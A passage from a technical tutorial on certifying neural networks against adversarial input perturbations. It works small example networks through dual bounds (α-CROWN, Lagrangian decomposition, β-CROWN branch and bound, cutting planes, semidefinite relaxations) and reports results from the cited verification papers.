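At the centre (0.5, 0) it equals 1.6 + 0.5α. The ℓ1 norm of its coefficients is (1 − α) + (1 + α) = 2 for every slope, so with ε = 1 the bound is

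$$J_A(\alpha) = -0.4 + 0.5\,\alpha.$$

In network B, $h_2$ is unstable too and contributes the upper line of its triangle. The linear function becomes $(\alpha - 0.625)\,x_1 + (\alpha + 0.625)\,x_2 + 1.1625$, and the bound is

$$J_B(\alpha) = \begin{cases} -0.4 + 0.5\,\alpha & \text{if } \alpha \le 0.625, \\ 0.85 - 1.5\,\alpha & \text{if } \alpha \ge 0.625. \end{cases}$$

Up to α = 0.625, a larger slope brings the coefficient of $x_1$ closer to zero, which offsets the growth in the coefficient of $x_2$. Beyond that point both coefficients grow, which is why CROWN's slope of 1 did so badly on this network.

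| α for $h_1$ | Bound for A | Bound for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 0.5 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| 0.625 | −0.0875 | −0.0875 |
| 0.8 | 0 | −0.35 |
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.65 |

Any slope above 0.8 certifies network A, and α = 1 gives its true minimum margin. For network B, the best slope is the one Wong and Kolter use, but it still gives a negative bound.

A single point of the relaxed problem shows why no better bound is possible for B. At the input (1, −1), $h_1$ is 0 and $h_2$ is 2. The real ReLU outputs 2 for $h_2$, but the triangle allows any value up to 0.625 × (2 + 1.5) = 2.1875. With that value, the relaxed margin is 0 − 2.1875 + 2.1 = −0.0875. Since the relaxed problem attains this margin, no lower bound on its minimum can exceed −0.0875. The true margin at this input is 0.1, so the relaxation gap is 0.1875, all from the triangle for $h_2$.

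### Gradient ascent on the slopes

A large network can have thousands of unstable neurons, too many to plot the curve for each slope. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses gradient ascent instead, in a method now known as α-CROWN. The program computes $J$ with one backward pass and differentiates it with respect to every slope, much as training differentiates the loss with respect to the weights. It then moves each slope in the direction that raises $J$ and clips it to the range $[0, 1]$.

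In network A, starting from α = 0.625 with a step size of 0.5, the first step gives α = 0.875 and a bound of 0.0375, which is already a certificate. The second step overshoots to 1.125, and correcting this to α = 1 gives a bound of 0.1. The same step size is too large for network B. Starting from CROWN's choice of α = 1, the slope moves to 0.25, 0.5 and then 0.75, jumping over the peak. The steps have to shrink for the search to converge, but every slope tried gives a valid bound, so the program can keep the best one.

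The slopes are dual variables of the triangle program, so for given pre-activation bounds $l$ and $u$, the best slopes reach the same optimum as a linear programming solver. Xu and colleagues point out that optimising the slopes can give a tighter bound than the usual solver approach, which keeps $l$ and $u$ fixed. Backward passes with their own slopes produce $l$ and $u$, and gradient ascent can optimise those slopes at the same time.

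Suppose the margin of network A is the input to a neuron in a further hidden layer. With α = 0.625, the neuron's pre-activation bounds are −0.0875 and 4.85, so it is treated as unstable and relaxed to a triangle of height 0.086. Running a solver for longer with these bounds does not remove the triangle. With α = 1, the lower bound is 0.1, so the neuron is stable and needs no triangle.

This advantage disappears if we also solve linear programs for the lower and upper bounds of every hidden neuron, because α-CROWN cannot produce tighter pre-activation bounds than those programs. But α-CROWN is much faster. Xu and colleagues used it in a complete verifier, which splits unstable neurons into cases, and report a speed-up of around 30 times over a basic verifier that bounds each case with a linear program, and up to three times over the best recent verifiers.

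Gradient ascent may still miss the best slopes in a deep network because products of slopes make $J$ non-concave. A product such as $\alpha_1\alpha_2$ can arise when a coefficient passes back through two unstable neurons. Dvijotham and colleagues had raised this objection to Wong and Kolter's form of the dual two years earlier and proposed a form that avoids it.

### The Lagrangian of the original problem

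Their dual starts from the original problem, with the real ReLU where the linear program has triangles. They state it as maximising a violation; with the signs reversed to match the margin, each equation of the network receives a vector of multipliers, and the Lagrangian is

$$\mathcal{L} = c^\top \hat z_k + \sum_{i=1}^{k-1} \nu_{i+1}^\top \left( W_i z_i + b_i - \hat z_{i+1} \right) + \sum_{i=2}^{k-1} \hat\nu_i^\top \left( \max(0, \hat z_i) - z_i \right).$$

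When the variables take the values that the network computes on an input, every bracket is zero and $\mathcal{L}$ equals the margin. We then drop the equations and let the variables move independently, with $z_1$ anywhere in the ε-ball, each $\hat z$ between its $l$ and $u$, and each $z$ between $\max(0, l)$ and $\max(0, u)$. These ranges still include the values that the network computes on every input in the ball, so the minimum of $\mathcal{L}$ over them cannot exceed the true minimum margin, whatever the multipliers are.

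The minimum is easy to compute because no two variables appear in the same product. Setting $\nu_k = c$ removes the scores, and three kinds of small problem remain:

- The input contributes $x^\top W_1^\top \nu_2 - \varepsilon \|W_1^\top \nu_2\|_1$, as in a linear classifier.
- Each hidden output $z_{i,j}$ has the coefficient $(W_i^\top \nu_{i+1} - \hat\nu_i)_j$. The minimum lies at the lower end of its range if the coefficient is positive and at the upper end if it is negative.
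- Each hidden input $v$ contributes the minimum of $\hat\nu \max(0, v) - \nu v$ between $l$ and $u$. For an unstable neuron this function consists of two straight pieces that meet at zero, so the minimum is the smallest of its values at $l$, 0 and $u$, which are $-\nu l$, $0$ and $(\hat\nu - \nu)u$.

Adding the constants $\nu_{i+1}^\top b_i$ completes the bound. Wong and Kolter's dual network corresponds to one choice of multipliers. If $\hat\nu_i = W_i^\top \nu_{i+1}$, the hidden outputs contribute nothing. If we also set $\nu = \frac{u}{u-l}\hat\nu$ for a negative $\hat\nu$, the hidden input contributes the same amount that the dual network subtracts. Another valid choice sets all multipliers except $\nu_k$ to zero. In network B, this leaves $z_1 - z_2 + 2.1$ with both hidden outputs free between 0 and 2.5, and its minimum is the interval bound of −0.4.

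The multipliers can take any value, so a program can search over them without correcting them. For example, a "slope" of 1.2 for $h_1$ in network B is outside the range that the dual network permits, but here it still gives a valid, though poor, bound of −1.45. The bound is also concave in all the multipliers together, because it is a sum of minima of linear functions, so any local maximum is also a global one. The direction of each step is given by how far each equation is from holding at the values that minimise $\mathcal{L}$. The search can stop at any time with a valid bound. Dvijotham and colleagues suggest using the same procedure to tighten $l$ and $u$, then running it again for the margin.

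Other attacks and activation functions change only the small problems. If an attacker may alter at most $s$ coordinates by up to ε each, the ℓ1 norm at the input becomes the sum of the $s$ largest absolute coefficients. For a sigmoid or tanh neuron, the minimum over $v$ has a different closed form.

The experiments used sigmoid and tanh networks, with up to 300 seconds for each test image and rival class. The certified error nearly matched the attack error for changes of up to 2 out of 255 brightness levels. The method also gave non-trivial certificates on CIFAR-10, which Dvijotham and colleagues believed were the first, although they admit that the adversarially trained network they certified was rather poor. They left out ReLU networks because they had proved that their best bound for those networks is no better than the linear program's.

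### Lagrangian decomposition

The Lagrangian dual has two multipliers per hidden neuron, and the bound is much looser when they are poorly matched. In *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, De Palma and colleagues (2020) use only one. They start from the triangle program and split the network into blocks. The first block contains the ε-ball and the first linear layer, and every other block contains the triangles of one hidden layer and the linear layer that follows. Neighbouring blocks each get their own copy of the hidden inputs $\hat z_i$ they share, and the multiplier $\nu_i$ enforces that the two copies agree.

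For any $\nu$, the blocks are again separate problems with closed solutions. In the notation above, the bound is

$$q(\nu) = \sum_{i=1}^{k-1} \nu_{i+1}^\top b_i + x^\top \hat\nu_1 - \varepsilon \|\hat\nu_1\|_1 + \sum_{i,j} \min_{l \le v \le u} \left( \hat\nu_{i,j} \max(0, v) - \nu_{i,j} v \right),$$

where $\hat\nu_i = W_i^\top \nu_{i+1}$ is now a calculation and not a free choice. The last sum runs over all hidden neurons. This looks like the dual network's $J$, except that each $\nu$ may take any value, at a cost that the last sum charges.

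Bunel and colleagues prove that $q(\nu)$ is never below the Lagrangian bound with the same $\nu$, whatever the other multipliers are. This is because the Lagrangian minimises over a neuron's input and output separately, while the decomposition minimises over both together, and two separate minima cannot add up to more than a joint one. In network B, with $\nu = (0.625, -0.625)$ for the two hidden neurons, the Lagrangian bound is −4.15 if its other multipliers are still zero, while the decomposition gives −0.0875. Both methods reach the same optimum after a complete search, so the decomposition's advantage is that its bound improves faster.

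The simplest solver updates the dual variables in the direction of the difference between the two copies, with a step size that the user has to choose. The proximal method adds a penalty on the squared difference, so it can calculate the best step size for its inner updates. Both solvers can start from Wong and Kolter's solution and improve it. Their operations resemble forward and backward passes, so one GPU can compute several hundred bounds at once.

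Bunel and colleagues first compared bounds on a small CIFAR-10 network, adversarially trained with ε = 8/255 and tested at ε = 12/255. Given equal time, the simple decomposition solver produced consistently tighter bounds than the Lagrangian method, and the proximal solver's bounds were tighter still on average. Wong and Kolter's single pass was the fastest method and gave the loosest bounds. The commercial solver Gurobi, which they ran to the optimum, gave the tightest bounds but was by far the slowest. Stopping Gurobi early made its bounds much worse without saving a comparable amount of time.

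They then used each method as the bounding step of a complete verifier that splits neurons into cases. The table shows the average time per robustness question on three CIFAR-10 networks and the share of questions unresolved after an hour.

| Bounding method | Base network | Wide network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 1,589 s, 10.6% open | 2,912 s, 50.7% open | 3,007 s, 54.0% open |
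| Lagrangian dual | 427 s, 6.5% open | 1,049 s, 20.0% open | 509 s, 9.6% open |
| Decomposition, simple solver | 377 s, 5.8% open | 920 s, 18.0% open | 390 s, 7.2% open |
| Decomposition, proximal solver | 369 s, 5.8% open | 891 s, 18.0% open | 385 s, 6.8% open |

On the base network, the verifier solved about 1,340 cases per question with Gurobi and 4,570 with the proximal solver. The proximal solver's slightly looser bounds led to more cases, but each took about a fifteenth of the time. Much of the difference in speed comes from hardware, since Gurobi ran on one processor and handled the cases one after another. Comparing the dual methods with each other is fairer because they all ran on the same kind of GPU. Changing from the Lagrangian to the proximal solver cut the average time by 14% to 24%.

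### Why the non-convex problem gives no better bound

The dual of the original problem gives no better bound than the dual of the relaxed one, even though it keeps the real ReLU. Each hidden neuron's term in the dual bound is the minimum of a linear function of the pair $(\hat z, z)$ over the ReLU's graph, and this minimum is attained at $(l, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ or $(u, u)$. These points are also the three corners of the triangle, and a linear function over a triangle attains its minimum at a corner. Replacing the graph with the triangle therefore changes none of these terms, for any multipliers.

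The same argument works for any curve, because a linear function has the same minimum over a set as over the smallest convex region around it. Salman and colleagues turned this into a general theorem. Fix the pre-activation bounds and let $p$ be the true minimum margin. Let $p_C$ be the minimum after replacing each layer's activation function with the smallest convex region around its graph, and let $d$ be the best bound from the Lagrangian of the original problem. Then

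$$d = p_C \le p.$$

Salman and colleagues prove this for the ReLU, the sigmoid, tanh, max pooling over separate windows and several other functions. The dual of the relaxed problem has the same best value, $p_C$, so solving it gives no tighter bound. The result covers Wong and Kolter's method, Fast-Lin, CROWN and both dual searches above. Salman and colleagues call this shared limit a convex relaxation barrier.

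In the theorem, "optimal" means using the best convex region for each layer separately. A convex region around the behaviour of the whole network can be smaller, as it is for network B. On the edge of the ball where $x_2 = -1$, $h_2$ ranges only from 0.5 to 2.5, so the neuron is always on there and its output at (1, −1) must be 2. The triangle allows 2.1875 at that input because its shape depends only on the range of $h_2$ over the whole ball, from −1.5 to 2.5. A relaxation that took the input into account could close the gap entirely. Neuron splitting, cutting planes and semidefinite programs all use this kind of information, but they require more computation.

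### Twenty-two CPU-years of linear programs

The gap between the barrier and the true value depends on the network, and measuring it requires solving the relaxation as well as possible. Salman and colleagues solved two linear programs for every hidden neuron, then one per rival class to bound the margins. They estimate that analysing ten test images on a network with 10,000 neurons takes about 100,000 programs, or 11 days at ten seconds each. Their whole experiment took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 machines.

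One test measured the error on MNIST for small fully connected networks. The table shows results for the paper's MLP-B architecture, which has two hidden layers of 100 neurons. "Greedy dual" is Wong and Kolter's Algorithm 1, and "dual training" means training to minimise their bound. The exact solver was limited to an hour per problem, so it gives only a range for the true robust error where it ran out of time.

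| Training of MLP-B | ε | Clean error | PGD error | Exact solver | Optimal LP | Greedy dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 2.05% | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| PGD | 0.03 | 1.53% | 4.17% | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 3.33% | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Dual | 0.1 | 4.09% | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| Dual | 0.3 | 39.22% | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

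For the PGD-trained network at ε = 0.1, solving every linear program to the optimum lowers the certified error by 9.75 percentage points. But the exact solver proves that the true robust error is at most 34.37%, so at least 27 points of the remaining certified error come from the relaxation itself. No choice of slopes or multipliers within this relaxation could certify those inputs. The solver had a time limit, but a longer run could only lower the 34.37% bound.

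The dual-trained network at ε = 0.1 has a similar PGD error but a much smaller gap. The greedy dual overestimates its true robust error of 14.45% by 3.87 points, and the optimal LP removes only 1.08 of them. Since the optimal LP also uses the best pre-activation bounds available to these methods, most of the excess must come from the triangle relaxation. Wong and Kolter's comparison with the linear program left open whether loose pre-activation bounds caused the excess for the 2018 MNIST network, but on this smaller network, at least, they contribute little.

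At ε = 0.3, by contrast, optimising the dual variables removes 6.68 of the 7.00 points of excess. Salman and colleagues discount this case because the network already misclassifies 39% of clean images, but it still shows that the barrier isn't always the main source of looseness.

A second test measured the largest certified radius on ten images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with convolutional and deeper networks. The last column gives the smallest ε at which PGD found an adversarial example, which is an upper bound on the true radius. All figures are averages over the ten images.

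| Network | Training | Greedy dual | Optimal LP | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional | Ordinary | 0.0150 | 0.0189 | 0.0527 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | PGD | 0.0734 | 0.0859 | 0.1552 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | Dual | 0.1532 | 0.1608 | 0.2267 |
| MNIST, nine hidden layers of 500 | PGD | 0.0208 | 0.0285 | 0.1295 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | Ordinary | 0.0075 | 0.0085 | 0.0201 |
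| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | PGD | 0.0243 | 0.0276 | 0.0379 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | Dual | 0.0673 | 0.0778 | 0.1570 |

The optimal LP radius is 5% to 37% larger than the greedy dual's, and the PGD radius is 1.4 to 4.5 times the LP radius. The gap between the PGD and LP radii is widest for the network with nine hidden layers, as expected if each layer adds some looseness to the next.

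This second test is weaker evidence than the first because it used only ten images and, without an exact solver, part of the gap to the PGD radius may be due to a weak attack. The search also measured the LP radii only in steps of 5% of the greedy radius. The improvement for the dual-trained MNIST network is exactly one step, so its true size is uncertain. Dual training brought the certified radius closer to the PGD radius than PGD training did on MNIST, but not on CIFAR-10.

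The experiment tests the relaxation on networks that were already trained. It does not establish that certificates must always be loose, since training can favour networks on which the relaxation works well. Salman and colleagues mention interval bound propagation, which had produced some of the best certified networks of the time even though its bounds are usually much looser than the LP's.

### Functions that a relaxation can bound exactly

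Training can only produce a suitable network if one exists. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, study this question for continuous piecewise linear functions, the functions that ReLU networks compute. They call the analysis of a network precise if the relaxation gives the function's true minimum and maximum on every box of inputs. Different networks can compute the same function, and the analysis may be precise for only some of them.

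The triangle relaxation can give exact bounds for functions of one variable. For example, the absolute value on [−1, 1] can be written as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Interval arithmetic bounds each ReLU by 0 and 1, which gives the range [0, 2]. The upper lines of the two triangles, $0.5(x + 1)$ and $0.5(1 - x)$, add up to 1, so the triangle relaxation gives the true range [0, 1]. An earlier theorem showed that no ReLU network computing the absolute value has a precise interval analysis. Baader and colleagues prove that every convex function of one variable can be computed by some network with a precise triangle analysis, and that the same holds for CROWN's relaxation with all lower slopes fixed at 0 or all at 1. Exponentially more networks for the same function have a precise analysis under the triangle relaxation than under CROWN's, which might make it easier to find one by training.

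With two or more variables, a precise triangle analysis is not always possible. The function $\max(x, y)$ equals $y + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - y)$. If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, $x - y$ lies between −1 and 1, and the upper line of its triangle is $0.5(x - y + 1)$. The relaxed output can then be as high as $0.5(x + y + 1)$, which reaches 1.5 at (1, 1), although the true output is at most 1. Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network that computes $\max(x, y)$ has a precise triangle analysis, so rewriting the network does not solve the problem. Yet the exact range of this function on any box is easy to find by evaluating it at two corners, because it never decreases in either variable.

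For such functions, neither better dual variables nor different weights can make the triangle relaxation exact on every box. Relaxing several neurons together is more powerful, at least with one input variable. In that case, Baader and colleagues show that a network with a single hidden layer can represent every function of this kind in a way that makes the multi-neuron relaxation exact.

The negative theorem applies only to exact bounds. Baader and colleagues cite an earlier result which guarantees that, for any continuous function on a bounded closed region and any tolerance above zero, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds are correct to within that tolerance on every box. The triangle relaxation is at least as tight as interval bounds, so the guarantee also applies to it. The result does not guarantee that the network will be small or that training will find it, and a wide gap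 in accuracy between certifiable and ordinary networks was still unexplained when the paper appeared.

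## Tighter certificates from neuron splitting, cutting planes and semidefinite duals

For network B, the best bound from the triangle relaxation is −0.0875, although the true minimum margin is 0.1. To get past this convex barrier, verifiers split neurons into cases, add constraints that link several neurons, or replace the linear program with a semidefinite one. Each method introduces new multipliers into the dual.

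### Splitting one neuron of network B

At any input, $h_2$ is either on or off, so we can bound the margin separately for inputs with $h_2 \le 0$ and inputs with $h_2 \ge 0$, and keep the lower of the two bounds.

Where $h_2 \le 0$, its ReLU outputs zero and the margin is $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1) + 2.1$. A slope of 0 for $h_1$ gives the bound 2.1. Where $h_2 \ge 0$, its ReLU passes the value through, so $h_2$ needs no triangle. This case reduces to the problem we already solved for network A, where the bound is $-0.4 + 0.5\alpha$, and α = 1 gives 0.1. Every input in the ball belongs to one of the two cases, so the margin is always at least 0.1 and network B is certified. The slope still matters, because Wong and Kolter's fixed value of 0.625 would give a bound of −0.0875 in the second case.

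Splitting on $h_1$ instead goes much less well. Where $h_1 \ge 0$, the first ReLU is linear, and the upper line of the triangle for $h_2$ gives

$$m \ge h_1 - 0.625\,(h_2 + 1.5) + 2.1 = 0.375\,x_1 + 1.625\,x_2 + 1.1625.$$

The minimum of this function over the ball is −0.65, which is worse than the bound without any split. It occurs at (−0.5, −1), where $h_1$ is −1.5, so this input does not belong to the case. The backward pass has fixed the neuron's state but still minimizes over the whole ball.

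β-CROWN, a component of the verifier α,β-CROWN, corrects this with one multiplier per split. Where $h_1 \ge 0$, the product $\beta h_1$ is non-negative for any β ≥ 0, so subtracting it from a valid lower bound leaves a valid lower bound. Where $h_1 \le 0$, we add $\beta h_1$ for the same reason. In the backward pass, the rule for a split neuron becomes

$$\nu = \hat\nu - \beta \;\text{ if the case has the neuron on}, \qquad \nu = \beta \;\text{ if it has the neuron off}.$$

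The rest of the dual network is unchanged. A program can raise the bound by gradient ascent on the slopes and the β multipliers together, setting any negative β to zero.

| Inputs covered | Bound with β = 0 | Best β | Bound with best β |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1 \ge 0$ | −0.65 | 0.375 | −0.0875 |
| $h_1 \le 0$ | −0.4 | 0.625 | −0.0875 |

Splitting on $h_1$ does not improve the bound here, even with the best multipliers. Recomputing the pre-activation bounds inside each case helps only where $h_1 \le 0$. There, the largest value of $h_2$ falls from 2.5 to 2, which raises that case's bound to 0.1. Where $h_1 \ge 0$, the range of $h_2$ does not change, and the case needs a further split on $h_2$.

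If a case fixes every neuron as active or inactive, the margin is linear in the input and the best β multipliers give its exact minimum over that case. The small linear program with multipliers $p$, $q$ and $r$ was such a case, and $p$ was the β for $h_1 \le 0$.

### Branch and bound

A verifier for larger networks repeats this step many times, in a search called branch and bound:

1. Compute the dual bound for the whole ball. If it is positive, stop with a certificate.
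2. Otherwise choose an unstable neuron and create one case with the neuron on and one with it off.
3. Bound both cases, and discard each case whose bound is positive.
4. Return to step 2 with the cases that remain.

The search ends with a certificate when no cases remain, or with a counterexample when it finds a misclassified input. Apart from rounding errors, it always reaches one of these results given enough time, so the method is complete. But the number of cases can double with each level of splitting, and the roughly 121 unstable neurons in Wong and Kolter's MNIST network allow about $3 \times 10^{36}$ cases. Branch and bound is practical only if most cases close after a few splits, which is most likely when the first bound is only slightly negative or few neurons are unstable. If the network has only a few inputs, as in aircraft collision avoidance, a verifier can split the input box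 instead of the neurons.

The Relusplitter benchmark shows how much unstable neurons affect verification. Its program makes some of a network's stable neurons unstable without changing the function the network computes. The rewritten networks are equally robust but harder to verify.

### Choosing which neuron to split

In Network B, the choice of neuron matters because splitting on $h_2$ completes the proof and splitting on $h_1$ does not. The two neurons have identical ranges, so a rule that uses only $l$ and $u$ has no basis for choosing between them. The last term of the dual bound is a better guide. It sums the penalties from the triangle relaxations, which are 0.9375 for $h_2$ and zero for $h_1$.

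*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how the usual branching rules developed. BaBSR estimates the effect of splitting each neuron from its bounds and the biases of earlier layers, without trying the split. Filtered smart branching (FSB), the standard rule in α,β-CROWN, uses BaBSR to make a shortlist and then tries one split on each candidate. Lookahead branching also considers the next level of splits.

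A good split should help in both cases, because both need a proof. For the verifier Marabou, Davis and colleagues count how many other neurons become stable in each case, $a$ and $b$, and compute

$$\frac{ab}{a + b + 1}.$$

A split that stabilises nine neurons in one case and one in the other scores about 0.8, while a split that stabilises five in each scores about 2.3. For α,β-CROWN, a similar formula is applied to the improvement in the bounds. Lookahead takes time, so it is used only for the first five rounds of splitting, where a bad choice would affect the most cases.

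In α,β-CROWN, lookahead brought consistent but small gains. On six sets of verification problems for image classifiers, it proved 413 properties that required branch and bound, compared with 411 for FSB, and reduced the average time by 15% to 24%.

Marabou gained more on some problems. With BaBSR as the underlying rule, lookahead raised the number of solved questions from 30 to 47 out of 235 on one benchmark. It did not change the number solved on another, and with one of the underlying rules it slightly reduced the number solved on two sets of MNIST networks. Lookahead saves time only on hard questions. One easy question took 2.48 seconds with it instead of 0.22, while a hard one took 66 seconds instead of 538.

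Trial splits can also reveal stable neurons. If a neuron's lower bound is non-negative whether another neuron is on or off, the first neuron is always on, whichever neuron the verifier then splits. In Marabou, using these facts cut the average time on one benchmark from 147.6 to 114.9 seconds but did not change the number of questions solved on another.

### Constraints that join several neurons

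A cutting plane is an extra linear inequality that removes part of the relaxed region without removing anything the verifier still needs to check. Network B has a simple one. Since $h_2 - h_1 = -2x_2$, the difference is at most 2. A ReLU never increases a difference between two values, so the outputs $z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1)$ and $z_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2)$ satisfy

$$z_2 - z_1 \le 2.$$

Two separate triangles do not imply this inequality. At the input (1, −1), they allow $z_1 = 0$ and $z_2 = 2.1875$, the point that kept the bound at −0.0875.

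To use the cut in the dual, give it a multiplier γ ≥ 0 and add $\gamma(z_2 - z_1 - 2)$ to the margin. This quantity is never positive on real inputs, so the sum is still a lower bound. The coefficients of the two outputs shrink from $(1, -1)$ to $(1 - \gamma, -(1 - \gamma))$. For γ between 0 and 1, the backward pass then gives

$$J(\gamma) = 2.1 - 2\gamma - 2.1875\,(1 - \gamma) = -0.0875 + 0.1875\,\gamma.$$

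Any γ from 0.47 to 1 certifies the network, and γ = 1 gives the true minimum of 0.1. No split is necessary.

GCP-CROWN does this for cuts in general. Suppose that we have several cuts, which together read

$$\sum_i \left( G_i \hat z_i + H_i z_i \right) \le d,$$

with one row per cut. In the backward pass, $H_i^\top\gamma$ joins the coefficients of the outputs of layer $i$, $G_i^\top\gamma$ joins those of its inputs, and the bound falls by $\gamma^\top d$. The pass remains a sequence of matrix products that a GPU can run quickly. A program can optimise γ by gradient ascent along with α and β, and any non-negative value gives a valid bound.

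Useful cuts are hard to find. The one for network B is almost the statement we wanted to prove, and we found it by looking at the two formulas. A large network has far too many groups of neurons to examine them all. GCP-CROWN can take cuts from a mixed-integer programming solver, a general program for linear problems in which some variables must be whole numbers, but running that solver on a large network takes a lot of computation.

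### Cuts from the search itself

Branch and bound produces cuts as a by-product. Suppose that the search has certified every input at which neuron 3 is on and neuron 7 is off. Let $\delta$ be 1 for a neuron that is on and 0 for one that is off. A counterexample elsewhere must then satisfy

$$\delta_3 + (1 - \delta_7) \le 1.$$

The relaxation allows each δ to take any value between 0 and 1, and in that form the inequality can tighten the bound in other cases too. Unlike the cut $z_2 - z_1 \le 2$, this one removes real inputs, but only ones the verifier has already proved safe. BICCOS, the method in α,β-CROWN that infers such cuts, also tries to drop neurons the proof did not need, because a cut with fewer neurons rules out more combinations.

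A linear lower bound can shrink the ball in a similar way. For network B, Wong and Kolter's slope gave $m \ge 1.25x_2 + 1.1625$. This bound is positive wherever $x_2 > -0.93$, so a failure could occur only in the strip with $x_2$ between −1 and −0.93. In that strip, $h_2$ ranges from 0.43 to 2.5, so it is stable. With α = 1 for $h_1$, the dual bound on the strip is 0.1, so the two bounds certify the whole ball without any splits.

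Clip-and-Verify, added to α,β-CROWN in 2025, uses linear constraints in this way to remove parts of a domain and to tighten pre-activation bounds. Its developers report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) that it reduced both problem size and total running time by over 50% when verifying neural Lyapunov functions, which are used to prove that a controlled system is stable. Those problems can have very few inputs (six in the competition's version), so the figure may not carry over to images with thousands of pixels.

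### One neuron over many inputs

A relaxation can also get past the barrier while treating one neuron at a time, if it considers all of the neuron's inputs. The triangle for $h_2$ depends only on the sum $x_1 - x_2$. A plane over both inputs fits better:

$$z_2 \le x_1 - 0.25\,x_2 + 0.75.$$

To check it, compare the two sides at the four corners of the ball:

| Corner $(x_1, x_2)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_2)$ | Plane |
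|---|---|---|
| (−0.5, −1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1.5, −1) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| (−0.5, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (1.5, 1) | 0.5 | 2 |

The ReLU of a linear function is convex, so if it lies on or below a plane at every corner of a box, it lies on or below that plane throughout the box. At (1, −1), the plane gives an upper bound of 2, which is the true output, while the triangle gives 2.1875. Using the plane for $z_2$ and α = 1 for $h_1$ gives $m \ge 1.25x_2 + 1.35$, whose minimum is again 0.1.

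The number of these planes can grow exponentially with the number of the neuron's inputs. A practical method therefore starts with the triangle relaxation and adds only planes that the current relaxed solution violates.

Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, limit computation by applying joint constraints to only a small group of neurons and using single-neuron bounds for the rest. They choose the group using the rules that other verifiers use to select a neuron for splitting, since those rules are already designed to identify neurons whose relaxation is too loose. They prove that the resulting bounds are never looser than the initial single-neuron bounds.

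With this method, Marabou solved 49% more robustness questions than the unmodified verifier, and its running time fell by 17%. The tests used fully connected MNIST classifiers and compared the method only with other bounding methods in Marabou. It is therefore unclear how much the method would add to a verifier such as α,β-CROWN, which already uses optimised slopes and cuts on a GPU.

Whether cuts save time depends on how much search they replace. On an easy input, one backward pass may finish before a solver has produced its first cut. If branch and bound would otherwise visit thousands of cases, a cut that tightens the bound in all of them can save time overall, even if it takes a long time to find.

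### The ReLU as quadratic constraints

A semidefinite relaxation starts from an exact description of the ReLU. For an input $\hat z$ and output $z$, take

$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge \hat z, \qquad z\,(z - \hat z) \le 0.$$

The two linear inequalities make both factors of the product non-negative, so the product can be at most zero only if one factor is zero. This means $z$ is either 0 or $\hat z$, and the inequalities require it to be the larger of the two. Known lower and upper bounds $l$ and $u$ on any variable $v$ in the network add another quadratic constraint, $(v - l)(v - u) \le 0$.

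The problem is now exact but non-convex. Multipliers again turn it into a bound. For network B, choose

$$\begin{aligned} \mathcal L = {} & 2.1 + 0.82\,h_1 - z_2 + 0.45\,z_2(z_2 - h_2) \\ & + 0.13\left((x_1 - 0.5)^2 - 1\right) + 0.89\left(x_2^2 - 1\right). \end{aligned}$$

For every input in the ball, $0.82h_1$ is at most $z_1$ and each of the last three terms is at most zero, so $\mathcal L$ never exceeds the margin. With these multipliers, $\mathcal L$ curves upwards in every direction, and its minimum over all values of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $z_2$ is about −0.0035. This minimum is therefore a lower bound on the margin throughout the ball.

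The best multipliers raise the bound to about −0.002, well above the −0.0875 from the triangles but still slightly too low to certify network B. If the constant in the margin were 2.15 instead of 2.1, the semidefinite bound would certify the network, but the triangle bound still would not.

The condition that $\mathcal L$ curves upwards becomes a condition on eigenvalues in a larger network. Rescale all activations, including the inputs, so that their known ranges are −1 to 1, and stack them in a vector $x$. For any non-negative multipliers λ, the Lagrangian has the form

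$$\mathcal L = c + g^\top x + \tfrac12 x^\top H x = c + \tfrac12\, y^\top M y, \qquad y = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ x \end{pmatrix}, \quad M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & g^\top \\ g & H \end{pmatrix},$$

where $c$, $g$ and $H$ depend on λ. Every entry of $y$ has a square of at most 1. Choose another non-negative multiplier $\kappa_i$ for each of these facts. If the matrix $M + \mathrm{diag}(\kappa)$ has no negative eigenvalue, then

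$$y^\top M y \;\ge\; -\sum_i \kappa_i y_i^2 \;\ge\; -\sum_i \kappa_i, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{margin} \;\ge\; c - \tfrac12 \sum_i \kappa_i.$$

The method is named after positive semidefinite matrices, which have no negative eigenvalues. If the smallest eigenvalue is $-s$, adding $s$ to every $\kappa_i$ makes the matrix positive semidefinite and lowers the bound by $s/2$ per entry. Any non-negative λ and κ can therefore produce a certificate after this correction.

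The extra information is in the products $z_2 h_2$ and $z_2^2$. The matrix represents how each pair of activations varies together, while the triangles give only their separate ranges.

### From a thousand activations to twenty thousand

Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang proposed this relaxation for robustness certificates in 2018. They used a standard interior-point solver, which needs memory proportional to the fourth power of the number of neurons and time proportional to the sixth. Their fully connected networks had about 1,000 activations, and solving one problem took 25 minutes on a four-core processor. A network with 10,000 activations would have needed about 10 petabytes of memory.

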